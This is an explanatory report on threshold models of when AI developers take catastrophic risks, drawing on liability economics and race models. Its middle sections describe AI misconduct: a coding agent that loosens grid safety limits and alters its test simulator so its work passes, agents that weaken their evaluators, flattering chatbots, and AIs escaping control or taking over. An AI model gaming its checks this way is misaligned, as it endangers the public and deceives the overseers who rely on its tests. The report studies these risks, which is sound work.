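# Capability, Incentives and Catastrophe: Threshold Models of When an AI Developer Can No Longer Be Restrained

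## The parts of a threshold model of catastrophe

A threshold model of catastrophe describes the point at which the developer of a dangerous technology stops holding back. The developer refrains from a risky step while it expects to lose more than it could gain, and goes ahead once the gain is larger. With artificial intelligence, the worry is that the gains grow with the technology while the penalties have a ceiling. A developer that keeps growing would then eventually find the risk worth taking, however much the rest of the world stands to lose.

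*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of punishment, traces the comparison of gain with expected punishment to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its modern revival to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. In the simplest case, people commit a harmful act if their gain exceeds the fine they expect to pay. If the expected fine equals the harm, they commit only the acts whose gain exceeds the harm, which is what society would want. Threshold models of AI catastrophe apply this reasoning to an actor who may cause more harm than any fine could match.

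The actor is a developer, meaning a company or state that builds advanced AI and decides how far and how fast to develop it. Its capability is what its technology can do, which most models treat as one number. A dangerous step is any decision that carries a chance of catastrophe, such as training a much stronger system or releasing one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. It lists several ways this could happen, including a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, a small group using AI to dominate everyone else, and a war that one state starts to stop another from building advanced AI first.

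The developer's incentive for caution opposes all this. It consists of everything the developer itself expects to lose by taking the step: penalties, liability, lost business and its own ruin. Harm to strangers counts only to the extent that it also harms the developer.

### A yardstick

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100, the average over many such gambles. Economists call someone who cares only about this average risk-neutral. Risk neutrality is a convenient assumption, but a slightly odd one for a disaster that can happen only once. A developer especially afraid of ruin would hold back sooner than a risk-neutral one.

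The literature has no standard threshold model. A simple inequality can still serve as a yardstick for comparing the published ones. The developer takes the dangerous step when

G > q × min(H, B)

where G is the developer's private gain from the step, q is the chance that the step leads to disaster, H is the harm that the disaster would do, and B is the penalty limit, the most that anyone can make the developer lose. The expression min(H, B) means whichever of the two is smaller.

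The closest published precursor is the model of accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). It covers people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since either would take everything. In a larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Society would want the plant only if its benefit exceeded the whole expected harm, but the utility compares the benefit with only the part of the harm it could be forced to pay for.

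Suppose now that an AI developer could gain $10 billion from a step with a 10% chance of disaster. The disaster would do $5 trillion of harm, and the developer can lose at most $1 trillion. Its expected loss is 10% of $1 trillion, or $100 billion, so it holds back. Society's expected loss is 10% of $5 trillion, or $500 billion. Both verdicts agree at a gain of $10 billion, and they come apart as the gain rises (society's balance here includes the developer's gain):

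| Gain from the step | Developer's expected balance | Society's expected balance |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | −$90 billion | −$490 billion |
| $300 billion | +$200 billion | −$200 billion |
| $600 billion | +$500 billion | +$100 billion |

If the gain is between $100 billion and $500 billion, the developer has an incentive to do something that harms society on balance. Making the disaster worse doesn't change that incentive. If H doubled to $10 trillion, society's expected loss would double, but the developer's would stay at $100 billion. A higher chance of disaster does raise the developer's expected loss, to $200 billion at q = 20%, but even a certain disaster cannot cost it more than B.

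A penalty limit of $1 trillion is a realistic order of magnitude for a leading AI company. Anthropic ended its first day of public trading in November 2026 with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), though its shares would be worth much less after a disaster. Harm could realistically exceed the limit. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A value of $5 trillion for H is modest, since 100 million deaths would come to $100 trillion even at $1 million a life. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the penalty limit matters for rich firms only in very large disasters, which are the kind considered here.

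The yardstick includes only losses that follow a disaster. A government could instead fine the step itself, whether or not disaster follows, as long as someone notices the step. In the example, a fine of $100 billion that was sure to be imposed would deter as much as a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion. Polinsky and Shavell count the smaller fine as an advantage of punishing acts when those who commit them have limited assets.

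### Two thresholds

Whether a step is dangerous and whether a developer wants to take it are separate matters, and each has its own threshold.

The safety threshold is the highest capability a developer can reach without serious danger, given present safety knowledge. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, described the underlying idea in the essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI systems it has built or released, and a "safety range", which extends to the most powerful systems it could build or release safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range.

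In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that help with that task. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. The earlier essay uses the analogy of an expedition into a dark cave where parts of the rock are covered in toxic slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that helps them see it (risk evaluation), and they must also be able to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

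Carlsmith calls this a toy model and lists what it omits. AI capability has many dimensions, so the safe zone is a region that the frontier can leave in more than one direction. Safety comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a standard, such as a fixed probability of failure. Developers also differ in their safety ranges, so one careful developer does not make the others careful.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formalizes a similar picture. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Carlsmith gives each developer its own frontier, but Fudenberg and Koh define the capability frontier as the higher of the two firms' capabilities, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on. The safety threshold advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' top speed, so if the firms always develop at top speed, the frontier must eventually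 pass the threshold.

The hazard rate in this model is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens at a given moment, if none has happened yet. It is zero while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold it is positive, and it can rise as the frontier moves further above. The total chance of catastrophe grows with the time spent above the threshold. A steady hazard rate of about 10.5% a year produces a 10% chance of catastrophe within one year, the same as q in the example, and a 65% chance within ten. If both firms pause while the frontier is above the threshold, their existing systems keep generating risk until safety knowledge catches up.

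The deterrence threshold is the capability above which a developer expects to gain more from a dangerous step than to lose. Suppose the gain starts at $10 billion and doubles with each generation of the developer's technology, while q, H and B keep their values from the example. The developer still holds back after three doublings, when the gain is $80 billion, but goes ahead after the fourth, when it is $160 billion. The deterrence threshold therefore lies between those two generations, and it would still lie there if the disaster were ten times worse.

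For a well-informed developer, catastrophe requires a capability beyond both thresholds. If safety knowledge stays ahead of the frontier, even a developer with no fear of penalties can take its next step without serious danger. If the expected loss still exceeds the gain, a developer that could build something dangerous leaves it unbuilt. Misjudgement breaks this double protection. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1%, when it is really 10%, expects to lose $10 billion instead of $100 billion, and it will take the step for any gain above that. (Both thresholds differ from the "capability thresholds" in companies' safety policies, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines as levels at which access to a model would significantly help someone to cause severe harm.)

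### The argument in four premises

With these parts in place, the case for pessimism is short:

1. The private gain from dangerous steps grows with the developer's capability.
2. Incentives for caution have a limit.
3. Capability keeps growing.
4. Nothing other than incentives restrains the developer.

Therefore every developer that keeps growing is eventually unrestrained.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines pieces from different authors. Since q is never more than 1, the expected loss can never exceed B, and any fine on the step itself is paid out of the same B. By the yardstick, the developer therefore goes ahead once the gain exceeds B, whatever the values of q and H.

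The inference holds only if the gain eventually grows past any fixed amount. A gain that kept rising towards a ceiling of $90 billion would never overtake an expected loss of $100 billion. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profit rises exponentially with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a leading firm's profit has no ceiling in their model. But they chose this formula to keep the analysis simple, so it is not evidence about real profits. It also describes a firm's total profit, while the argument concerns the extra profit from the dangerous step.

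The claim that incentives have a limit seems the safest of the four if the limit is a firm's present assets, as in Shavell's model. It seems weaker if developers become richer as they become more capable, because then they also have more to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so the potential loss grows with capability. They find that when the hazard is high enough, a race at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, meaning at least one firm would do better by slowing down. For the argument to work in such a setting, the gain from dangerous steps must outgrow the potential loss, which is a much stronger claim than that a limit exists.

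Sources also disagree about whether the prospect of its own ruin deters a developer. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the common belief that a large enough disaster will restrain everyone. A developer that waits may suffer the same ruin because a rival deploys, so in Tan's model the size of a shared disaster doesn't affect the decision of when to deploy. Only a penalty that falls solely on the responsible developer does. Carlsmith is more hopeful and gives an example with two countries. If neither rushes to build superintelligent AI, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%; if one does, it is 50%. Each then has a selfish reason to hold back as long as the other does, since winning may not be worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk. The disagreement depends largely on what each competitor expects its rival to do, and the yardstick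 cannot settle it because it includes only one developer.

There is good evidence that capability has been growing. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score to April 2024. But this evidence covers only a few years, and the argument requires growth to continue at least until the gain passes the limit. Developers could stop the growth, at least for a time, by exercising capability restraint in Carlsmith's sense.

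The last claim is that only incentives restrain developers. This excludes conscience, as well as governments that physically prevent a step, for instance by cutting off the computing power for it. Even a little conscience would make a developer much more cautious. In the example, $4 trillion of the harm falls on other people. A developer that gave that harm a tenth of normal weight would add $40 billion to its expected loss, so it would hold back from any gain below $140 billion instead of $100 billion. This added expected loss grows with H without limit. Fudenberg and Koh remark that firms which take losses to society into account would find it easier to slow down together.

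It is hard to judge from real developers' conduct how much such concern influences them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry may have to pace development so that society has time to adapt. One would expect such a pause equally from a developer that cares about other people and from one that fears lawsuits and lost customers.

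## Capability: how it raises danger and how it can lower it

In the running example, each new generation of technology changed only the developer's private gain. But capability can affect every term of the inequality G > q × min(H, B). It can increase the harm a disaster would do and the gain from a risky step, and it can help the developer avoid penalties and work safely.

### Four effects on the yardstick

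The first row of the table repeats the example: a 10% chance of disaster, $5 trillion of harm, a $1 trillion penalty limit, and a gain that starts at $10 billion and doubles with each generation. Every other row changes one thing.

| Change | Gain above which the developer goes ahead | Doublings until it does | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | 4 | $500 billion |
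| Harm doubles | $100 billion | 4 | $1 trillion |
| Disaster becomes twice as likely | $200 billion | 5 | $1 trillion |
| Gain starts twice as high | $100 billion | 3 | $500 billion |
| Developer escapes half of all penalties | $50 billion | 3 | $500 billion |
| Safer work makes disaster half as likely | $50 billion | 3 | $250 billion |

As before, a larger disaster doesn't move the deterrence threshold, though extra harm would make the developer more careful if the total stayed below $1 trillion. Capability can also make disaster more likely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that more capable AI is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. The higher risk raises the threshold for a well-informed developer, but even if disaster were certain, the developer in the example would go ahead at the seventh doubling, when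 the gain reaches $1.28 trillion.

A faster-growing gain brings the threshold closer, but it is unclear how fast the gain grows with capability. In Gan's model, the quality of AI services rises tenfold during a period of rapid progress, but customers value each further improvement less, so the same computing power becomes only about three times as valuable to them. The developer's profit could grow faster or slower than this benefit to customers. A prize for finishing first would add to the gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how such a prize can weaken incentives for safety.

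Skill at avoiding penalties lowers the developer's expected loss without lowering anyone else's. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mention that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. A disaster that killed 100 million people would be harder to hide than excess emissions, though investigators might still struggle to trace it to one company. Concealment seems a bigger problem for fines on the risky step, which work only if someone notices the step. A separate argument is that a developer might become too powerful to punish.

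Capability used for safety lowers the chance of disaster. Gan writes the hazard rate as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is the AI's capability, h is the danger from each month spent at that capability, k is the danger from each unit of further progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. With Gan's baseline numbers, ordinary safety work halves the hazard about every eight months. A developer that races through the whole period in 18 months faces a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces this to 51%. The 75% is a judgement that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result shows only what follows if that judgement is right. Gan's baseline also lets better AI speed up capability research tenfold while safety research stays equally productive throughout. If better AI helped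 with safety research too, the risk would fall further.

In the yardstick, safety progress can create risk because it also lowers the developer's expected loss. Suppose the gain is $80 billion. At a 10% chance of disaster, the developer holds back, so there is no risk. At 5%, its expected loss is only $50 billion and it goes ahead, although society's expected loss is $250 billion. The developer takes the step once the chance falls below 8%, but society would want it to wait until the chance is below 1.6%. Safety progress that lowers the chance from above 8% to between these two thresholds therefore creates a risk that society would not want the developer to take.

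### The developer and its AI

In the yardstick, "capability" means the developer's capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which capability also belongs to the developer. Each competitor has some level of capability and separately chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. But in Gan's model, capability belongs to the AI system.

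A developer's capability and its AI's capability usually grow together, but they have different effects. Penalties act on the developer, so a company's fear of bankruptcy does not restrain an AI that has escaped its control. A developer can also be good at making AI powerful without being good at making it do what anyone wants. The next two models concern the AI's capability, so they are mainly about q, the chance that a step leads to disaster.

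### Why competence can be more dangerous than incompetence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues mathematically that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal tends to cause a catastrophe. The model has a designer, an AI agent and an environment. The designer's preferences are too complex to write down in full, so the agent receives a simplified version, called a proxy. For example, the number of tests a program passes is a proxy for how good the program is. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning it rates outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes the proxy first. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy score.

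A catastrophe is any result below a chosen threshold between two baseline values. The first is the best expected result from an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues call this the contemporary value, because such an agent leaves the world roughly as it was. The second, the primordial value, is the best expected result from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes.

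The more knowledgeable agent does worse because it takes skill to reach an extreme outcome, so weak or random behaviour is safe. This is a plausible assumption of the model, but the theorems don't prove it. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network with random settings falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would do everything in its power to rearrange the world to suit that goal, probably with catastrophic results.

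The main theorem states how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the line:

information ≥ D / a

Here a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far the line lies above the primordial value. If the line is v and the primordial value (plus half its standard deviation) is w, then

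D = v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w))

With logarithms to base 2, D is a number of bits.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. In this case w can be the primordial value alone. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe and that the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. Then D is only about 4 bits. But if any particular outcome is attainable in only one environment in a trillion, the proxy must contain at least 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes, of information about what the designer wants. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to cover enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be.

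The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing the designer hates one kind of blackout reveals nothing about how they value a slightly different one. Real preferences are more regular, so a second theorem groups outcomes of equal value, and a becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues' argument that grouping helps little covers only the special case in which similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. If the agent could almost always reach some broad group of outcomes, such as "everything stays much as it is", a would be close to 1. The required information in the simple case would then fall to about 4 bits, and the theorem would no longer show that a safe goal is hard to specify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that whether an incomplete goal is dangerous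 depends on the task, the environment and the actions available.

In one example, a utility company asks a coding agent to reduce outages on its electricity grid while passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit. A very capable agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. The company could forbid these two tricks once it knew about them, but it could not list every possible trick in advance.

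Limiting the agent's capability can make even a poor proxy useful. In the third theorem, the agent starts from a random mixture of the best uninformed behaviours and shifts towards those with higher proxy scores, while a penalty discourages it from moving far from the mixture. With no pressure to optimise, it achieves the contemporary value. A little pressure improves the result by making it favour the better of these fairly harmless behaviours. With too much pressure, it seeks out extreme outcomes that the proxy rates wrongly, and the first theorem applies again. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They prove that, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit beats the contemporary value at some amount of pressure, as long as the starting behaviours aren't all equally good. They don't show how to find the right amount. In practice,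 developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping training early.

None of this shows that developers will cause a catastrophe. The model has no rivals, penalties or bystanders, and its designer suffers from every bad outcome, so the designer would have good reason to limit the agent's capability. A real developer has less reason to do so if it keeps the profits while strangers bear most of the harm. The theorems also don't cover agents that keep learning what people want as they work. They may not cover the many AI systems that stop learning after release either, because those systems may not be pursuing a fixed goal in the required sense. Marklund and colleagues leave that case to future research.

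### The capability trap

In the electricity example, the agent tampered with the test of its own work. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) studies when an agent would find such tampering worthwhile. It begins with a milder problem, which arises because an evaluation covers only some aspects of the quality of an agent's work. An agent that responds to evaluation puts too little effort into the rest, as when a chatbot flatters its users because they reward pleasant answers more reliably than accurate ones.

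Wang and Huang prove that this problem grows when agents use more tools, unless spending on evaluation keeps up. Each tool can fail by itself, and so can each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator able to check five things per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

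So far the agent takes the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that above a critical level of capability, it would start using some of its resources to weaken the evaluation, for instance by producing work that is harder to judge. At low capability, the agent gains more from putting all its effort into the task, but at high capability, extra effort on the task brings less and less while the reward for fooling the evaluator keeps growing. Just above the critical level, a more capable agent might therefore leave the people it works for worse off than a less capable one would. Wang and Huang call this range a capability trap.

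Both the critical level and the trap are conjectures. The argument for a critical level assumes that evaluations get no better at covering the agent's work as the agent becomes more capable, and Wang and Huang have not shown in general that tampering, once worthwhile, stays worthwhile. The trap also requires a sharp change at the critical level. The assumption about evaluation looks the most doubtful, because developers could use better AI to improve their evaluations. If the trap exists, though, a developer would have trouble noticing it. Its tests would look reassuring just as they became unreliable, so it would underestimate q and take steps that it would have avoided out of self-interest if it had estimated q correctly.

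### Are reckless developers too incompetent to be dangerous?

A hopeful objection to the threshold argument is that careless developers also tend to be incompetent. If so, developers that ignore safety would be too badly run to build anything catastrophic, and those able to build it would be careful.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Besides Volkswagen, they mention Boeing, whose managers knew of flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down before crashes that killed 346 people. Both companies are still very large. These examples are hand-picked survivors, and companies that cut corners and went bankrupt are easy to forget. Still, the examples show that a reckless company can be very capable.

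Evidence from AI companies is mixed. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine of them. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The same week, xAI's Grok 4.5 came fourth in a ranking of AI models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), behind only models from OpenAI and Anthropic and ahead of all of Google's. In August Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.5's successor scored 61, within two points of the leader. The objection looked stronger by late October, when Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in Artificial Analysis' revised ranking.

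The companies with the best safety grades tend to have the best models, but one company with a failing grade had a model close to the best. Reckless developers would be harmless only if they stayed below the safety threshold for good, so trailing the leader by a few months is not enough. The leaders' grades are also poor evidence of caution. No company scored above a C− for its handling of existential risks, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous.

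When weak developers are reckless, their weakness may be the cause. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, which offered a way to catch up. Developers who are reckless for this reason might not stay behind.

### Capability is not one number

Threshold models usually place each developer or AI system on a single scale of capability. A single scale summarises test results fairly well. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that one dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores of 96 AI model versions on twelve tests. But several dimensions predicted the results of a withheld test better than one did, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one score but acknowledges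 that a model can be better than another at programming and worse at interpreting images. The single dimension may also be losing importance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that its share of the variation fell from 92% to 64% after models specialised in reasoning appeared, although the second figure comes from only four models.

A strong common dimension would not prove that all abilities must grow together. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so their scores would rise together even if developers could have improved some abilities and left others alone. In Zhu's data, release date alone explains about half of the variation in the main dimension. Tests of programming or science also don't measure how much a developer could earn, how much harm its AI could do, how easily it could escape penalties or how safely it could work.

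The relative growth of these abilities affects both when the developer goes ahead and when society would want it to. In the original example, the developer goes ahead at the fourth doubling of its gain, while society would want it to wait until the sixth. If safer work halves the chance of disaster with each generation, the developer goes ahead at the second doubling, and society would want it to wait only until the third. But if the harm from a disaster also doubles each time, society's expected loss stays at $500 billion, so society would again want the developer to wait until the sixth doubling, while the developer would still go ahead at the second.

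## How large an incentive for caution can be

So far this report has treated the chance of disaster as fixed, but a developer can usually lower it by spending money on safety. The penalty limit therefore affects both whether a developer takes a dangerous step and how carefully it works. Shavell's model of injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause covers both decisions.

### How the limit weakens care

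An injurer in the model chooses a level of care, x, which stands for what the care costs. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm H, and the injurer owns assets y, which play the part of the penalty limit B. Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If it is risk-neutral, it chooses x to minimise

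x + p(x) × min(H, y)

Society's cost is x + p(x) × H, because somebody bears the harm that the injurer cannot pay for. Each cost is lowest where one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. If −p′(x) is the drop in probability that the next dollar buys, society's best level of care satisfies

−p′(x) × H = 1

and the injurer's satisfies

−p′(x) × min(H, y) = 1

When y is smaller than H, the same drop in probability is worth less to the injurer than to society, so the injurer spends less on care than society would want. An injurer with very few assets takes no care at all, because even the first dollar spent on care would save it less than a dollar.

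Suppose the disaster in the running example has a 10% chance of happening if the developer does no safety work, and that spending x billion dollars on safety cuts the chance to 10% ÷ (1 + x). Nobody knows the real relationship, and this formula is used because it is easy to calculate with. The harm is still $5 trillion. Society would want the developer to spend $21.4 billion, which brings the chance down to 0.45%. A developer that can lose at most $1 trillion spends $9 billion and accepts a chance of 1%. Spending another $12.4 billion would reduce society's expected harm by $27.6 billion, but the developer's expected loss by only $5.5 billion.

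Under the negligence rule, by contrast, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell assumes that this standard is the level of care best for society. Meeting it frees the injurer from all liability, which is worth much more to the injurer than a slightly smaller chance of an accident. In the example, meeting the standard costs the developer $21.4 billion. Falling short has an expected cost of $19 billion, made up of $9 billion for safety work and $10 billion for a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion. The developer therefore chooses to be negligent, but one with more than $1.25 trillion to lose would meet the standard.

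| Most the developer can lose | Safety spending under strict liability | Chance of disaster | Safety spending under negligence | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | none | 10% | none | 10% |
| $100 billion | $2.2 billion | 3.2% | $2.2 billion | 3.2% |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 1% | $9 billion | 1% |
| $1.75 trillion | $12.2 billion | 0.76% | $21.4 billion | 0.45% |
| $5 trillion | $21.4 billion | 0.45% | $21.4 billion | 0.45% |

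A rich developer can be fully careful under a negligence rule even though it could never pay for the disaster. I would not rely heavily on this result, because it requires courts to know how much care is enough, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

Under negligence, a careful developer also pays nothing for the risk that remains. After $21.4 billion of safety work, society still expects to lose $22.4 billion, so it would want the step only if the gain exceeded $43.7 billion, the sum of the two. The careful developer goes ahead for any gain above $21.4 billion under negligence, whereas a developer with $5 trillion to lose would require a gain above $43.7 billion under strict liability.

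It is uncertain even whether strict liability or negligence produces more care. Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't use up the injurer's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. A firm bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety effectively costs it less. The discount is small when accidents are unlikely. At a 1% chance of disaster, a dollar of safety work effectively costs the developer 99 cents.

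### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

Small oil companies in Texas used to be able to avoid cleaning up after themselves by going bankrupt. A 2001 law required every operator to post a bond, so that money would be available even if the operator had none. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law's staggered introduction to measure its effects. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply.

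The rule drove an extra 5 to 7% of all operators out of business that year. Boomhower estimates that 28% of the smallest fifth left, up from 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Operators that left under the new rule abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells per lease than those that had left earlier. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69%. The blowout figure is the least certain because it rests on monthly totals for the whole state, but using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison still gives a drop of 51%.

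The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large drillers' violations hardly changed, as Shavell's model predicts for firms that could already pay for the damage they might do. Part of the drop in accidents came from the worst small operators leaving and larger, cleaner firms taking over their production, so it overstates how much individual firms changed their behaviour. The drop still suggests that firms with little to lose had been taking risks that firms with more to lose would have avoided.

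Leaking fuel tanks provide evidence on insurance. In the late 1980s, American regulators began to require the owners of underground tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show they could pay to clean up a leak. Michigan and Illinois set up state funds that covered every owner at the same price, regardless of the condition of their tanks. Both funds ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher petrol tax, while Michigan closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks.

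Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that after Michigan moved from a state fund to private insurance, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. They estimate that the change prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. The fall was not due to careful owners choosing private insurance, because any owner with access to a subsidised state fund would use it. But since the study compares two kinds of insurance, it is stronger evidence for charging by risk than for insurance in general. Fines would probably have reduced leaks less, because small tank owners can escape them through bankruptcy, as Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*

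Firms can also lower their own penalty limit. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value oil and gas wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms. The wells produce about as much afterwards, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer could likewise put its riskiest project into a subsidiary with few assets, or license a model to a start-up with nothing to lose. Shavell proposes extending liability to parent companies and others who control the injurer and have assets.

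### What a leading AI developer could lose

The oil and petrol firms were mostly small, whereas the largest AI developers could pay for almost any ordinary accident. In 2025 *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, but that most start-ups could not. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could survive it depended on whether investors would put in more money. That answer is out of date for Anthropic, which has since raised $119.5 billion from its stock-market listing and a private share sale (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026).

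Cash in the bank is a good guide to what victims could collect from a developer, but the value of its shares is a better guide to deterrence because that is what the owners would lose. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and EconoTimes gives $1.25 trillion as OpenAI's latest target for its private valuation. The owners would lose such sums in a catastrophe even though victims could never collect them. Much of the loss would come from customers and investors leaving before any court had ruled, and damages could come only from what was left.

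Owners might also expect the government to rescue them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail. If the owners in the example expected the government to save half of their $1 trillion, their expected loss would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion. But the people who run a company have more at stake than its shares. Shavell suggests criminal liability for people who would not be deterred by losing their assets, because even someone with no money can be imprisoned.

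The fines in laws written for advanced AI are tiny beside these amounts.

| Law | Highest fine for the developer of an advanced general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in the form agreed at its signing in December 2025 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| European Union's AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

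The two American laws mainly punish developers for withholding information, such as by not publishing a safety plan or not reporting a serious incident. A fine of $1 million is less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value. The European fine grows with turnover and could reach $1.8 billion for a developer with a turnover of $60 billion. Even that would add less than 2% to the $100 billion that the developer in the example already expects to lose. However, a developer would pay these fines on top of any damages, and can be fined without causing a disaster. The European Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, which could cost far more than the fine.

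### When nobody is left to sue

After human extinction, nobody could claim, award or pay damages. The developer's owners and staff would lose everything too, which may deter them, though less so if they think a rival would cause the disaster anyway. The threat of a lawsuit would add nothing to that deterrent, and it would add little if people survived but an AI system or a small group had taken control of the courts. State insurance would not help either because, as Trout notes, neither a government nor a company can pay for an existential catastrophe.

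Any legal charge for such a disaster must therefore come before it. Like a fine on the step itself, the charge need only cover the expected harm. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage, but whose expected damage is only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A firm worth $1 million could easily pay a charge equal to the expected damage, even though it could not pay for the accident.

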